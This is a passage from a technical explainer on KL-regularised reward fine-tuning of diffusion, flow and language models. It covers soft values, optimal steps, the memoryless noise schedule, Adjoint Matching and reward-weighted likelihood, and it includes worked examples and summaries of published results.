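It determines the soft value of every earlier state, starting from $v(x) = r(x)$ at the finished outputs. In the example, $0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 4.5 = 2.1$, so the soft value at the start is $\ln 2.1 = 0.742$, which equals $\log Z$. The corresponding Bellman equation in ordinary reinforcement learning takes the maximum over actions. The value here is called "soft" because the logarithm of an average of exponentials replaces that maximum.

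This replacement makes the problem much easier because the equation is linear in $e^{v/\alpha}$. Control theorists used this fact long before anyone fine-tuned a generative model. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) credit the formula for the soft value to a 2005 paper by Kappen, and cite Todorov's 2006 work for the link between this kind of control and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Tang works through the continuous-time version in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*. The equation for the best achievable value is hard to solve because it contains the square of the value's gradient. Rewriting it in terms of $e^{v/\alpha}$ removes the square. The Feynman–Kac formula, a classical result, then expresses the solution as an average over runs of the uncontrolled system, so one can find the best control from those runs.

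For fine-tuning, the uncontrolled system is the pretrained model, which is easy to sample from. Estimating the average is harder, because rare completions with very high rewards can dominate it. Training methods differ in practice largely in how they learn soft values or avoid them.

The recursion changes if outside events, such as a search result, enter midway. The version Liu uses applies the logarithm-of-exponentials average only to the model's own choices and takes a plain average over outside events. Applying the logarithm-of-exponentials average to both would give the exact posterior, with its over-optimistic planning. It would also take far more samples to learn, with the number growing exponentially with the length of the task divided by $\alpha$.

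### The optimal step

Choosing the next state is a small version of the original problem, with the soft value of the next state in place of the reward. The solution therefore has the same form:

$$p^*(s' \mid s) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(s' \mid s)\, e^{v(s')/\alpha}}{e^{v(s)/\alpha}}.$$

The soft Bellman equation ensures that dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. At the first step, the optimal probabilities are $0.8 \times 1.5/2.1 = 0.571$ for A and $0.2 \times 4.5/2.1 = 0.429$ for B. After A, the digits 0 and 1 have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and after B they have 1/9 and 8/9.

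Using the plain average reward in place of $v$ would give A and B probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which is too low for B. Using the reward itself is worse, since a reward function usually has no sensible value for a half-finished output. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, warn against a version of this mistake in diffusion models, pushing each noisy sample in the direction that raises $r$. The correct push is proportional to the gradient of the soft value, which agrees with $r$ only at the end of generation.

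### What the optimal steps produce

In their tutorial, Uehara and colleagues state several consequences of the step formula. The main one is that running the optimal steps in order produces outputs distributed exactly as $p^*$. To see why, multiply the step probabilities along a path. Each intermediate factor $e^{v(s_k)/\alpha}$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so only the two ends remain:

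$$\prod_{k=0}^{N-1} p^*(s_{k+1} \mid s_k) = p_{\text{pre}}(s_1, \dots, s_N)\, \frac{e^{v(s_N)/\alpha}}{e^{v(s_0)/\alpha}} = p_{\text{pre}}(s_1, \dots, s_N)\, \frac{e^{r(x)/\alpha}}{Z}.$$

Every path to the same output has the same tilt, so adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in $x$ gives $p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}/Z$, which is $p^*(x)$. In the example, $0.571 \times 2/3 = 0.381$ for A1 and $0.429 \times 8/9 = 0.381$ for B1, as before.

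Stopping the product early gives the distribution of the intermediate states:

$$p^*(s_k) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(s_k)\, e^{v(s_k)/\alpha}}{Z}.$$

At every stage, the optimal model's states follow the pretrained distribution tilted by the soft value, with the same normalising constant $Z$.

The last result runs backwards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that state $s_k$ came before a given $s_{k+1}$ is $p^*(s_k)\, p^*(s_{k+1} \mid s_k) / p^*(s_{k+1})$. Substituting the formulas above cancels every soft value and leaves

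$$p^*(s_k \mid s_{k+1}) = p_{\text{pre}}(s_k \mid s_{k+1}).$$

For a language model this is trivial, because a text determines its own prefixes. For a diffusion model, it means fine-tuning changes how often each image appears but not the relative probabilities of the routes to it. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the noising process that creates a diffusion model's training data. If the pretrained model reverses that process exactly, the optimal model reverses the same process applied to samples from $p^*$.

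### How errors at single steps add up

The previous section showed that $J(p)$ falls short of its maximum by $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The same identity has a step-by-step form. Take any model with step probabilities $p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)$ and charge the penalty at each step:

$$J_{\text{path}}(p) = \mathbb{E}_p\Big[r(x) - \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \log \frac{p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)}{p_{\text{pre}}(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)}\Big].$$

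The formula for the optimal step allows $p^*$ to replace $p_{\text{pre}}$ in the denominator, at the price of a difference of soft values:

$$\alpha \log \frac{p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)}{p_{\text{pre}}(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)} = \alpha \log \frac{p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)}{p^*(s_{k+1} \mid s_k)} + v(s_{k+1}) - v(s_k).$$

Summed along a path, the differences telescope to $v(s_N) - v(s_0) = r(x) - \alpha \log Z$. The reward then cancels against the $r(x)$ at the front of the objective, and what remains is

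$$J_{\text{path}}(p) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s_k) \,\|\, p^*(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\Big].$$

The shortfall is therefore the sum of the errors at each step, averaged over the states that the trained model visits. Liu gives a version that also covers random transitions. For the pretrained model in the example, the choice of letter contributes 0.117 nats. The error in the choice of digit is 0.059 nats after A and 0.464 after B, but B comes up only a fifth of the time, so the digits contribute 0.140 on average. The total is 0.257, the same as before.

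Requiring each path to satisfy the equation for the optimal step, instead of maximising $J_{\text{path}}$, is the idea behind path consistency learning.

### Path KL and output KL

The penalty in $J_{\text{path}}$ is the KL divergence between whole paths, while the penalty in $J$ compares only finished outputs. For a language model they are the same, since each string has a single path. For a diffusion model they differ, and only the path version is practical to compute. When both models use normal steps with the same variance, each step contributes

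$$\frac{\lVert \rho_\theta(x_t, t) - \rho_{\text{pre}}(x_t, t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2},$$

averaged over the samples that the fine-tuned model visits.

The path KL is never smaller. One can describe a path by first giving its output and then the route that led there, and the divergence splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}) = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{output}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\text{route} \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{pre}}(\text{route} \mid x)\big)\big].$$

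The last term cannot be negative. It penalises changes of route that do not change the outputs. If the pretrained model reaches an image by two routes equally often and the fine-tuned model always takes one of them, the output KL for that image is zero but the path KL is $\ln 2$.

Uehara and colleagues use this split in their continuous-time paper to explain why the path penalty still leads to the right target. The path objective $J_{\text{path}}$ is at most $J$, and the two are equal when the routes to each output keep their pretrained proportions. The optimal steps keep those proportions, so $p^*$ maximises both objectives.

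Away from the optimum, the gap can be large. In one experiment in the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned a diffusion model to generate eight-letter DNA sequences that bind to a human protein, and reported a path KL of 82. There are only 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences. If the pretrained model produced them all equally often, the output KL could not exceed $\ln 65{,}536 \approx 11.1$ nats. KL figures from diffusion papers are therefore not directly comparable with those from language models.

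### When the first step is fixed

All of these results assume that fine-tuning can change every step. Suppose that in the four-output example it can change the digits but not the letters, which keep their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The best digits after each letter are the same as before, so the outcome is:

| | A0 | A1 | B0 | B1 | Expected reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal letters and digits ($p^*$) | 0.190 | 0.381 | 0.048 | 0.381 | 1.056 | 0.742 |
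| Fixed letters, optimal digits | 0.267 | 0.533 | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.739 | 0.625 |

The output with the highest reward now appears less than half as often as it should. The shortfall in $J$ is 0.117, which is precisely the error in the choice of letter. In general, with the first step fixed, the best remaining steps give

$$p(x, s_1) = p_{\text{pre}}(x, s_1)\, e^{(r(x) - v(s_1))/\alpha}.$$

Subtracting $v(s_1)$ compares each output only with others that share its first step, so B1 gets no credit for B being a better first step than A.

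A language model avoids this problem because it samples its first token in the same way as the others. A diffusion model usually doesn't avoid it, because its starting noise normally comes from a fixed normal distribution that fine-tuning doesn't change. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting error the *initial value function bias*. Its size depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the final image. Take a one-dimensional model whose starting noise and outputs both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation $c$ between them. With reward $r(x) = x$ and $\alpha = 1$, the target is a normal distribution with mean 1. If the starting noise is fixed, the best achievable distribution has mean $1 - c^2$, which is 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9.

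The shift vanishes at a correlation of 1, as with a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise after the start. Many image generators work this way, including most *flow-matching* models, which learn a velocity that carries noise smoothly to an image. The soft value of the starting noise then equals the reward of the one image it leads to, so the tilt is $e^0 = 1$ everywhere. The step penalty gives the same result. It divides by $\sigma_t^2$, so when $\sigma_t = 0$ the penalty for any change is infinite and the best penalised model is the pretrained one.

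Gao and colleagues also keep the starting noise fixed, yet they prove that the path objective has the right optimum. The results are compatible because the proof assumes that the pretrained model reverses a noising process that ends in the same pure-noise distribution whatever the original sample was. The starting noise then carries no information about the output, so the correlation is zero and there is no bias to remove. How closely a real model meets this condition depends on its sampler.

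### Tuning the starting distribution

An obvious remedy is to fine-tune the first step as well. The best distribution of starting noise follows from the usual formula:

$$p^*(s_1) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(s_1)\, e^{v(s_1)/\alpha}}{Z}.$$

Tang proves this by first finding the best denoising from each starting point, then choosing among starting points, using each one's soft value as its reward.

The tilted starting distribution is generally no longer normal and may have several peaks, so sampling from it requires another model. In the continuous-time paper, Uehara and colleagues propose ELEGANT, which estimates the soft value of the starting points, trains a second diffusion process to generate good ones, and then fine-tunes the original model. In a test on fluorescent proteins, it reached a slightly higher reward than PPO with a KL penalty (0.98 against 0.96) with about a third of the path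 KL (32 against 95). It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the starting distribution, because ELEGANT also used the gradient of the reward and PPO did not. ELEGANT also needs some noise during sampling, so it doesn't work with purely deterministic models.

### The memoryless schedule and Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the starting distribution only moves the work elsewhere, and propose making the starting noise irrelevant instead. The same trained network can generate images with more or less fresh noise at each step, as long as a correction to the direction of movement compensates for it. Adding more fresh noise then leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged but makes each output depend less on its starting noise. With enough fresh noise early on, the output becomes independent of the starting point. Every starting point then has the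 same soft value, $\alpha \log Z$, and the fixed-start solution equals $p^*$.

They call this the *memoryless noise schedule*. For the common flow-matching model that moves in a straight line from noise at time 0 to an image at time 1, the variance of the fresh noise per unit of time is

$$\sigma(t)^2 = \frac{2(1-t)}{t}.$$

The memoryless noise schedule is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. The standard sampler for the original diffusion models is already memoryless in the limit of many small steps, so the bias mainly affects the faster deterministic samplers that have largely replaced it. In a one-dimensional demonstration, fine-tuning with constant noise produced visibly wrong distributions, while fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule matched the target.

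Only the fine-tuning has to use this schedule. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the fine-tuned network can then sample from $p^*$ with any amount of noise, including none. They also prove that no other schedule has this property in general.

The schedule works with any training method for the path objective. The paper adds one of its own, *Adjoint Matching*, which needs a differentiable reward. The best adjustment to the direction of movement at a noisy sample $x$ is proportional to the gradient of the soft value, and differentiating the definition of $v$ gives this gradient as an average:

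$$\nabla v(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\text{the gradient of } r \text{ at the output, carried back to } x \,\big|\, x\big].$$

"Carried back" means applying the chain rule through the pretrained model's steps along the path. The average runs over the optimal model's paths, which are not available during training, so the algorithm uses those of the current model. Each round has four stages:

1. Generate complete paths from the current model with the memoryless schedule.
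2. Compute the reward's gradient at each finished output.
3. Carry it back along the path through the frozen pretrained network.
4. Train the model by least squares, so that its departure from the pretrained velocity at each point matches the resulting vector, suitably scaled.

The targets are wrong at first because the paths come from a model that is not yet optimal. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal model is the only stationary point of the expected loss. The older *adjoint method* differentiates the whole objective, including the penalty and the trained model's own adjustments. Adjoint Matching leaves out terms whose average is zero at the optimum, so each round takes less computation and the gradient can be less noisy. It also avoids weighting samples by $e^{r/\alpha}$, a technique whose variance, according to the paper, grows exponentially with dimension.

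The very large early noise is a practical drawback. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, return to deterministic sampling and replace the KL penalty with one on the size of the change in velocity, which stays finite without noise. They acknowledge that their method no longer reaches the exact tilted distribution $p^*$, but report much faster convergence. They also carry the reward's gradient back through only the last few steps, where they find that most of the useful adjustment happens. This cut the time per update on FLUX.2-Klein, an image model with four billion parameters, from 345 seconds to 32. For a developer who mainly wants better-looking images, the speed may be worth the loss of exactness.

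## Value-weighted and reward-weighted maximum likelihood

Unlike Adjoint Matching, weighted maximum likelihood doesn't need the reward's gradient. It draws steps from the pretrained model and trains on them much as pretraining did, but gives larger weights to steps that lead to better outputs. *Value-weighted* maximum likelihood computes each weight from the soft value of the state the step leads to, while *reward-weighted* maximum likelihood uses the final reward.

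### From forward KL to a weighted likelihood

At a state $s$, the forward KL from the optimal step to the trained step is

$$\sum_{s'} p^*(s' \mid s) \log p^*(s' \mid s) - \sum_{s'} p^*(s' \mid s) \log p_\theta(s' \mid s).$$

Only the second sum depends on $\theta$. Substituting the formula for the optimal step turns that sum into an average over the pretrained model's steps:

$$\sum_{s'} p^*(s' \mid s) \log p_\theta(s' \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{(v(s') - v(s))/\alpha} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s)\big].$$

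Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising a weighted log-likelihood. The factor $e^{-v(s)/\alpha}$ is the same for every step out of $s$, so dropping it doesn't change the best step from $s$, only how much $s$ counts relative to other states. This leaves the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim u}\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{v(s')/\alpha} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s)\big],$$

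where $u$ is the roll-in distribution.

In the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$, the weights for A and B are 1.5 and 4.5. A model that fits the weighted letters reaches the optimal probabilities, 0.571 for A and 0.429 for B.

If the network is flexible enough to fit every state, the choice of $u$ does not affect this answer, because the loss treats each state separately. Partial outputs can then come from the pretrained model, the current model or a database, as long as they cover the states the optimal model visits. A less flexible network will be most accurate on the states that $u$ produces most often.

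### Replacing the soft value with the final reward

The loss still contains the soft value, which is hard to learn for a half-denoised image. Uehara and colleagues show in their tutorial that one can do without it. By definition, $e^{v(s')/\alpha}$ is the average of $e^{r(x)/\alpha}$ over the pretrained model's completions of $s'$. A single completion therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the weight. The weight enters the loss linearly, and $\log p_\theta(s' \mid s)$ doesn't depend on how the path continues, so the average loss stays the same:

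$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim u}\, \mathbb{E}_{s', x \sim p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{r(x)/\alpha} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s)\big].$$

After B, for instance, the weight is 1 half the time and 8 the other half, which averages to the required 4.5. Sampled rewards can't replace the soft value in the same way, because the soft value is higher than the average reward.

The pretrained model has to complete the path. If a model that has already learned the optimal digits completes it instead, the average of $e^r$ is 1.67 after A and 7.22 after B. Training the letter on these weights gives B a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.429. The weights favour B too much because the soft value already accounts for the improvement in the digits.

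### The algorithm for diffusion models

Each update in the algorithm of Uehara and colleagues has four stages:

1. For every denoising step $t$, run the current model from pure noise as far as $x_t$.
2. Take the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ with the pretrained model, and let the pretrained model finish the sample.
3. Compute the reward of the finished sample $x_0$ and the weight $e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}$.
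4. Adjust $\theta$ to reduce the weighted squared error $e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\, \lVert x_{t-1} - \rho_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2 / \sigma_t^2$, summed over samples and steps.

The squared error is the negative log-density of a normal step, up to a constant and a factor of two. A normal distribution with fixed variance can't match the optimal step exactly, so the fit reproduces only the optimal step's mean. This mismatch disappears as the steps become small.

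Every denoising step needs its own batch of paths, because the switch to the pretrained model comes at a different point for each $t$. With 50 steps and 16 paths per step, one update uses 800 paths. Rolling in with the pretrained model as well takes much less compute, since one path then serves every step and the data can be reused indefinitely. But the network then gets little training on noisy samples that are common under the fine-tuned model and rare under the pretrained one.

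Uehara and colleagues note that the loss closely resembles the pretraining loss with a weight attached. One can also use the pretraining loss itself by generating finished samples, adding fresh noise to them, and weighting each sample's loss. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for flow-matching models this fits the original distribution multiplied by the weight. The procedure needs no step probabilities, so it also works with deterministic samplers, which have no usable ones.

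Uehara and colleagues list low memory use as an advantage of the method. However, its weights are undefined at $\alpha = 0$, and they expect it to have trouble producing rewards far above those in its samples. They recommend it mainly when the reward is a learned approximation, because staying near the pretrained model is then useful.

### Which distribution the weights fit

For language models, the simplest version draws complete responses from the pretrained model and applies one weight to all of a response's tokens. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any choice of weight, this training fits the distribution proportional to the sampling probability times the weight. With samples from $p_{\text{pre}}$, only weights proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$ give $p^*$. If the samples come from another distribution $q$, the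 weight must also include the factor $p_{\text{pre}}/q$.

Many practical methods instead weight each output by its reward. This requires non-negative rewards and fits the model to a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, r(x)$. In the example, A1 gets a probability of 0.571 and B1 0.429, while A0 and B0 get zero. Expected reward is 1.287, above the 1.056 of $p^*$ at $\alpha = 1$, but the KL is 0.828. The penalised objective is therefore 0.460, slightly below the pretrained model's 0.485.

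Linear weights also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward would lower the fitted probability of B1 from 0.429 to 0.207, whereas the same shift multiplies all exponential weights by a constant and leaves the fitted probabilities unchanged. With a pass/fail reward, linear weights keep only the passing outputs, in their original proportions. This is the limit of $p^*$ as $\alpha$ falls to zero, so linear weighting may tilt the model much more than the developer intended.

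Linear weights can be the right choice for a penalty other than KL. *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights for a family of penalties. KL gives exponential weights, whereas the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability, gives weights that are linear in the reward above a threshold and zero below it.

They also allow negative weights, which push the model away from poor samples. *SIFR* (2026) similarly argues that positive weights give no explicit signal to unlearn low-reward samples. With unlimited data, positive weights are enough, because probabilities sum to one and raising the probability of good outputs lowers that of the others. But in a finite batch, a sample with a weight near zero contributes almost no gradient, so the computation used to generate it is mostly wasted.

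In a DNA design test, Ma and colleagues compared weightings by the median predicted activity of the generated sequences. An existing method with exponential weights scored 6.52, linear weights 6.54 and squared weights 6.77. Allowing weights as low as −0.3 raised the score to 7.45, but allowing them as low as −0.5 lowered it to 5.62 and made it vary widely between runs. These scores measure only reward, so they don't show which weighting came closest to the KL-regularised optimum.

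### The cost of uneven weights

When a few samples carry most of the weight, the rest of the batch contributes little. The *effective sample size* measures this as a fraction of the batch:

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}\, w)^2}{\mathbb{E}\, w^2}.$$

It is 100% when all weights are equal, and $1/N$ when one sample out of $N$ has all the weight. For complete outputs from the pretrained model in the four-output example, the values are:

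| | Weight of A0 and B0 | Weight of A1 | Weight of B1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 2 | 8 | 52% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1 | 4 | 64 | 17% |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 1 | 16 | 4,096 | 10% |

A thousand samples at $\alpha = 0.25$ are therefore equivalent to about a hundred equally weighted ones. The fraction can't fall much further here, because as $\alpha$ decreases it approaches the pretrained probability of the best output, which is one tenth. With a pass/fail reward, it approaches the pass rate. If the pretrained model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the target consists mostly of correct answers, it takes on the order of 10,000 samples to get one useful one.

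For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-\sigma^2/\alpha^2}$ of the number of samples, or $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of $p^*$ from the pretrained model. At 6 nats, the lowest KL target that Ziegler and colleagues used, this fraction is about one in 160,000.

Soft values reduce the problem because they average over what happens after the step. For the choice of letter at $\alpha = 1$, the weights 1.5 and 4.5 give an effective sample size of 75%, compared with 52% for final rewards. The gain depends on good estimates of the soft value, and errors in them introduce a bias that more samples won't remove.

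Raising the weights to a power below one also evens them out, but this changes the target. For exponential weights, a power of 0.5 is the same as doubling $\alpha$. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) tests this with a different kind of weight, which corrects for differences in how often two policies visit each state. The full weights had a median effective sample size of 1.4%, and training with them gave worse results than training without weights. A power of 0.5 raised the median effective sample size to 54% and gave the best results of the powers tested.

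Weighted maximum likelihood cannot assign a weight to an output that is missing from the data. Shu and colleagues show that a model restricted to a stored set of outputs $S$ falls short of the maximum of $J$ by at least $\alpha \ln(1/p^*(S))$, however long it trains. In the example, ten draws from the pretrained model have a 35% chance of missing B1. If they miss it, the shortfall at $\alpha = 1$ is at least 0.480, which is worse than the pretrained model's 0.257. A real network spreads some probability to outputs similar to those in its training data, so the shortfall may be smaller in practice, but further passes over the same data can't be relied on to recover the missing outputs.

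### Refitting a model to its own samples

The natural response to poor coverage is to sample from the improved model, which produces good outputs more often. If the method otherwise stays the same, however, the target changes. As in fine-tuning by rounds with an updated reference model, each round multiplies the previous result by $e^{r/\alpha}$. After $k$ perfect rounds, the model is proportional to

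$$p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{k r(x)/\alpha}.$$

This is the optimum for the coefficient $\alpha/k$. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, B1 reaches 0.753 after two rounds, the same value as in the target for $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0.983 after four. The pretrained model still appears in the formula, but its influence decreases with every round.

Fan and colleagues prove this result for flow matching and show that the limit is a model that produces only the best output. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) calls the effect *accumulated tilting*. It finds the same recursion in methods that have a KL penalty but keep updating the reference model, and links the recursion to reward hacking. *SIFR* gives the resulting collapse as one reason iterative reward fine-tuning fails in practice.

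In practice, training rarely completes a round before drawing new samples. With one gradient step per batch, the tilt grows more slowly than the number of updates, but nothing stops it growing. The gradient of the weighted likelihood on the current model's own samples is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[e^{r/\alpha}]$, which has no KL term and is maximised by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

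There are several ways to use fresh samples while keeping the original target. The algorithm of Uehara and colleagues takes only the roll-in from the current model. One can also sample whole outputs from the current model $p_k$ and multiply each weight by $p_{\text{pre}}(x)/p_k(x)$, as the result of Shu and colleagues requires. As $p_k$ approaches $p^*$, the corrected weights approach the constant $Z$, and the effective sample size approaches 100%. The ratio is easy to compute for a language model. For a diffusion model, one has to use the ratio of whole-path probabilities instead, which can vary widely.

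Fan and colleagues penalise the *Wasserstein distance* between the fine-tuned and pretrained models, which measures how far probability has to move between outputs to turn one distribution into the other. They chose it because computing the KL of a continuous flow takes a lot of computation, and they derive an upper bound on the distance that training can use. The resulting model balances reward against this distance, but it is not the KL-regularised $p^*$.

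Accumulated tilting can also be useful if the number of rounds is chosen in advance. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) splits one large tilt into $N$ small ones, each with $1/N$ of the exponent. With 20 to 200 rounds, it recovered the exact target on a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, which is a very easy case. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) also moves towards the target in small steps, on the grounds that the variance of the weights usually makes direct reweighting untenable.

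Using multiple rounds raises the effective sample size even in the four-output example. Going directly to the target for $\alpha = 0.5$ gives an effective sample size of 17%, while two rounds at $\alpha = 1$ reach the same target with 52% in the first round and 63% in the second. However, errors in an early round carry over to later ones, since each round starts from the model fitted in the previous one.

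### Older methods and their moving anchor

In much of the earlier work, repeated tilting was intended. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to a 1997 paper by Dayan and Hinton, which applied expectation-maximisation (EM) to reinforcement learning. EM fits models with unobserved variables by alternating two steps. The E-step computes the distribution of the unobserved variables under the current model, and the M-step refits the model to that distribution by maximum likelihood.

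Here the unobserved variable is the generation path, and the observation is the event "optimal" from the Bayesian reading. The E-step reweights the current model by $e^{r/\alpha}$, and the M-step is weighted maximum likelihood. EM raises the probability that the model's output is optimal, which is $\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[e^{r/\alpha}]$ up to a constant. EM changes the prior after each round, whereas Korbak and colleagues keep it fixed and look for the posterior.

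Peters and Schaal's *reward-weighted regression* (2007) applied this idea to robot control. Fan and colleagues give its update as the old policy multiplied by the exponential of the scaled reward. *Relative entropy policy search*, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2010, sets $\alpha$ indirectly by limiting the KL divergence between each new policy and the data it learns from. Ma and colleagues similarly adjust the coefficient automatically so that the weights don't become too uneven.

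*Advantage-weighted regression* (Peng et al., 2019) replaces the reward in the exponent with the *advantage*, which is the return from an action minus the average return from the same state. Subtracting this average multiplies all the weights at a state by the same number, so it leaves the best step there unchanged, but it stops states with generally high rewards from dominating the loss.

The same issue arises with prompts. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. A prompt that the pretrained model solves 90% of the time then has an average weight of 6.75, while one it solves 1% of the time averages 1.06. Without correction, the easy prompt counts more than six times as much. Shu and colleagues therefore divide each weight by that prompt's own normalising constant, which they estimate from the sampled responses.

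Advantage-weighted regression can learn from a fixed dataset, in which case the policy that collected the data remains the anchor. If new data keeps replacing the old, the anchor moves, as it does in EM. Recent methods for generative models differ mostly in whether and how the anchor moves.

### Recent versions

VIDD, a method by Su and colleagues, applies value-weighted maximum likelihood to biomolecules. The roll-in shifts from the pretrained model to the current one during training, and a periodically updated copy of the current model generates the step used for training. To estimate the soft value, VIDD predicts the finished sample with one pass through the network and uses the reward of that prediction. This is fast, but the prediction is an average over possible endings, and the average of two good molecules may not be a good molecule. Uehara and colleagues note that more samples don't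 reduce this error.

The table compares median results for VIDD with those for one-shot reward-weighted training on the pretrained model's samples. Higher is better in each row.

| | Pretrained | One-shot | VIDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein: match to a target rich in beta sheets | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| DNA: predicted activity | 0.14 | 1.17 | 7.44 |
| Small molecule: docking score | 7.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
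| Protein binder for PD-L1: predicted binding confidence | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.818 |

VIDD also scored above a PPO-style baseline on these tasks. On docking, choosing the best of 32 pretrained samples scored higher than VIDD, at 10.2, but required 32 times as much sampling. Diversity on the PD-L1 task fell from 0.90 to 0.55, and VIDD's DNA sequences resembled the natural dataset less than those from one-shot training did (a correlation of 0.51 against 0.83).

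Su and colleagues attribute the method's stability to forward KL and off-policy data. The one-shot baseline also uses both, so they can't explain the large gap between it and the method. The method also draws fresh samples, which give better coverage, and moves the anchor, which permits a much stronger tilt. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and a fair test would compare the methods at the same KL from the pretrained model.

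Lee and colleagues' method, DAV, searches for high-reward samples to train on instead of weighting samples in the loss. At each denoising step, it generates several candidates, steers them with the reward's gradient if the reward is differentiable, and selects among them by estimated soft value. It then trains the model on the selected paths with ordinary maximum likelihood. Each search starts from the current model, so the tilt towards high reward accumulates over successive rounds. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

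The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on 40 animal prompts to increase a predicted aesthetic score. ImageReward, a model of human preferences not used in training, served as a check on reward hacking.

| | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

The fixed anchor lowered the aesthetic score by about a point but improved both of the other measures. Lee and colleagues also tried weighting paths by exponentiated reward instead of searching, but this did not raise the aesthetic score, as one would expect if very few samples had useful weights. Keeping the search target from the first round fixed did not raise it either. This is harder to interpret, because an exact fit to a fixed target should still raise the reward. The approximations in the search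 may be responsible, or the first target may have been too close to the pretrained model.

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pretraining loss but uses weights that are linear in the reward and can be negative. For each prompt, the current model generates 24 images, and each image's weight is its reward minus the group average, divided by a standard deviation. The method adds fresh noise to the finished images and applies these weights to the flow-matching loss, which moves the model towards images with above-average rewards and away from the others. Xue and colleagues call this a policy-gradient method. The constant part of the weights has no effect on average when the model trains on its own samples, so the weighted likelihood term only increases expected reward, and a separate penalty has to limit how far the model moves.

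The paper's main theoretical result is that a training target computed from the finished image has the same optimum as the next sample, which still contains noise, but less variance. Methods that use the probability of each denoising step in effect train the network to predict that noisy sample. In pretraining tests on two standard image datasets, training with the noisier target took substantially longer to reach the same quality. The argument probably also applies to the step-by-step algorithm of Uehara and colleagues, which uses the same kind of noisy target.

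On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the method raised the score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, from 0.63 to 0.985. It matched the human-preference score of Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient baseline, in 28 GPU hours instead of 956. The reported saving on GenEval is less clear, since the results table gives a factor of 16.5 and a figure caption gives 8. The penalty compares the current model with a moving average of its own recent weights, so it slows the model's changes but doesn't keep it close to $p_{\text{pre}}$. The results show how quickly the method gains reward, but they are little evidence of how well it would fit a target defined by a fixed reference model.

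## Path consistency learning

Value-weighted maximum likelihood can start from any partial output, but the step it trains on must come from the pretrained model or have a corrected weight. Path consistency learning (PCL) removes this restriction by training a model to reduce the squared error in an equation that the optimal model satisfies along every generation path.

### The consistency equations

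Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal step and rearranging gives

$$\frac{v(s)}{\alpha} + \log p^*(s' \mid s) = \frac{v(s')}{\alpha} + \log p_{\text{pre}}(s' \mid s).$$

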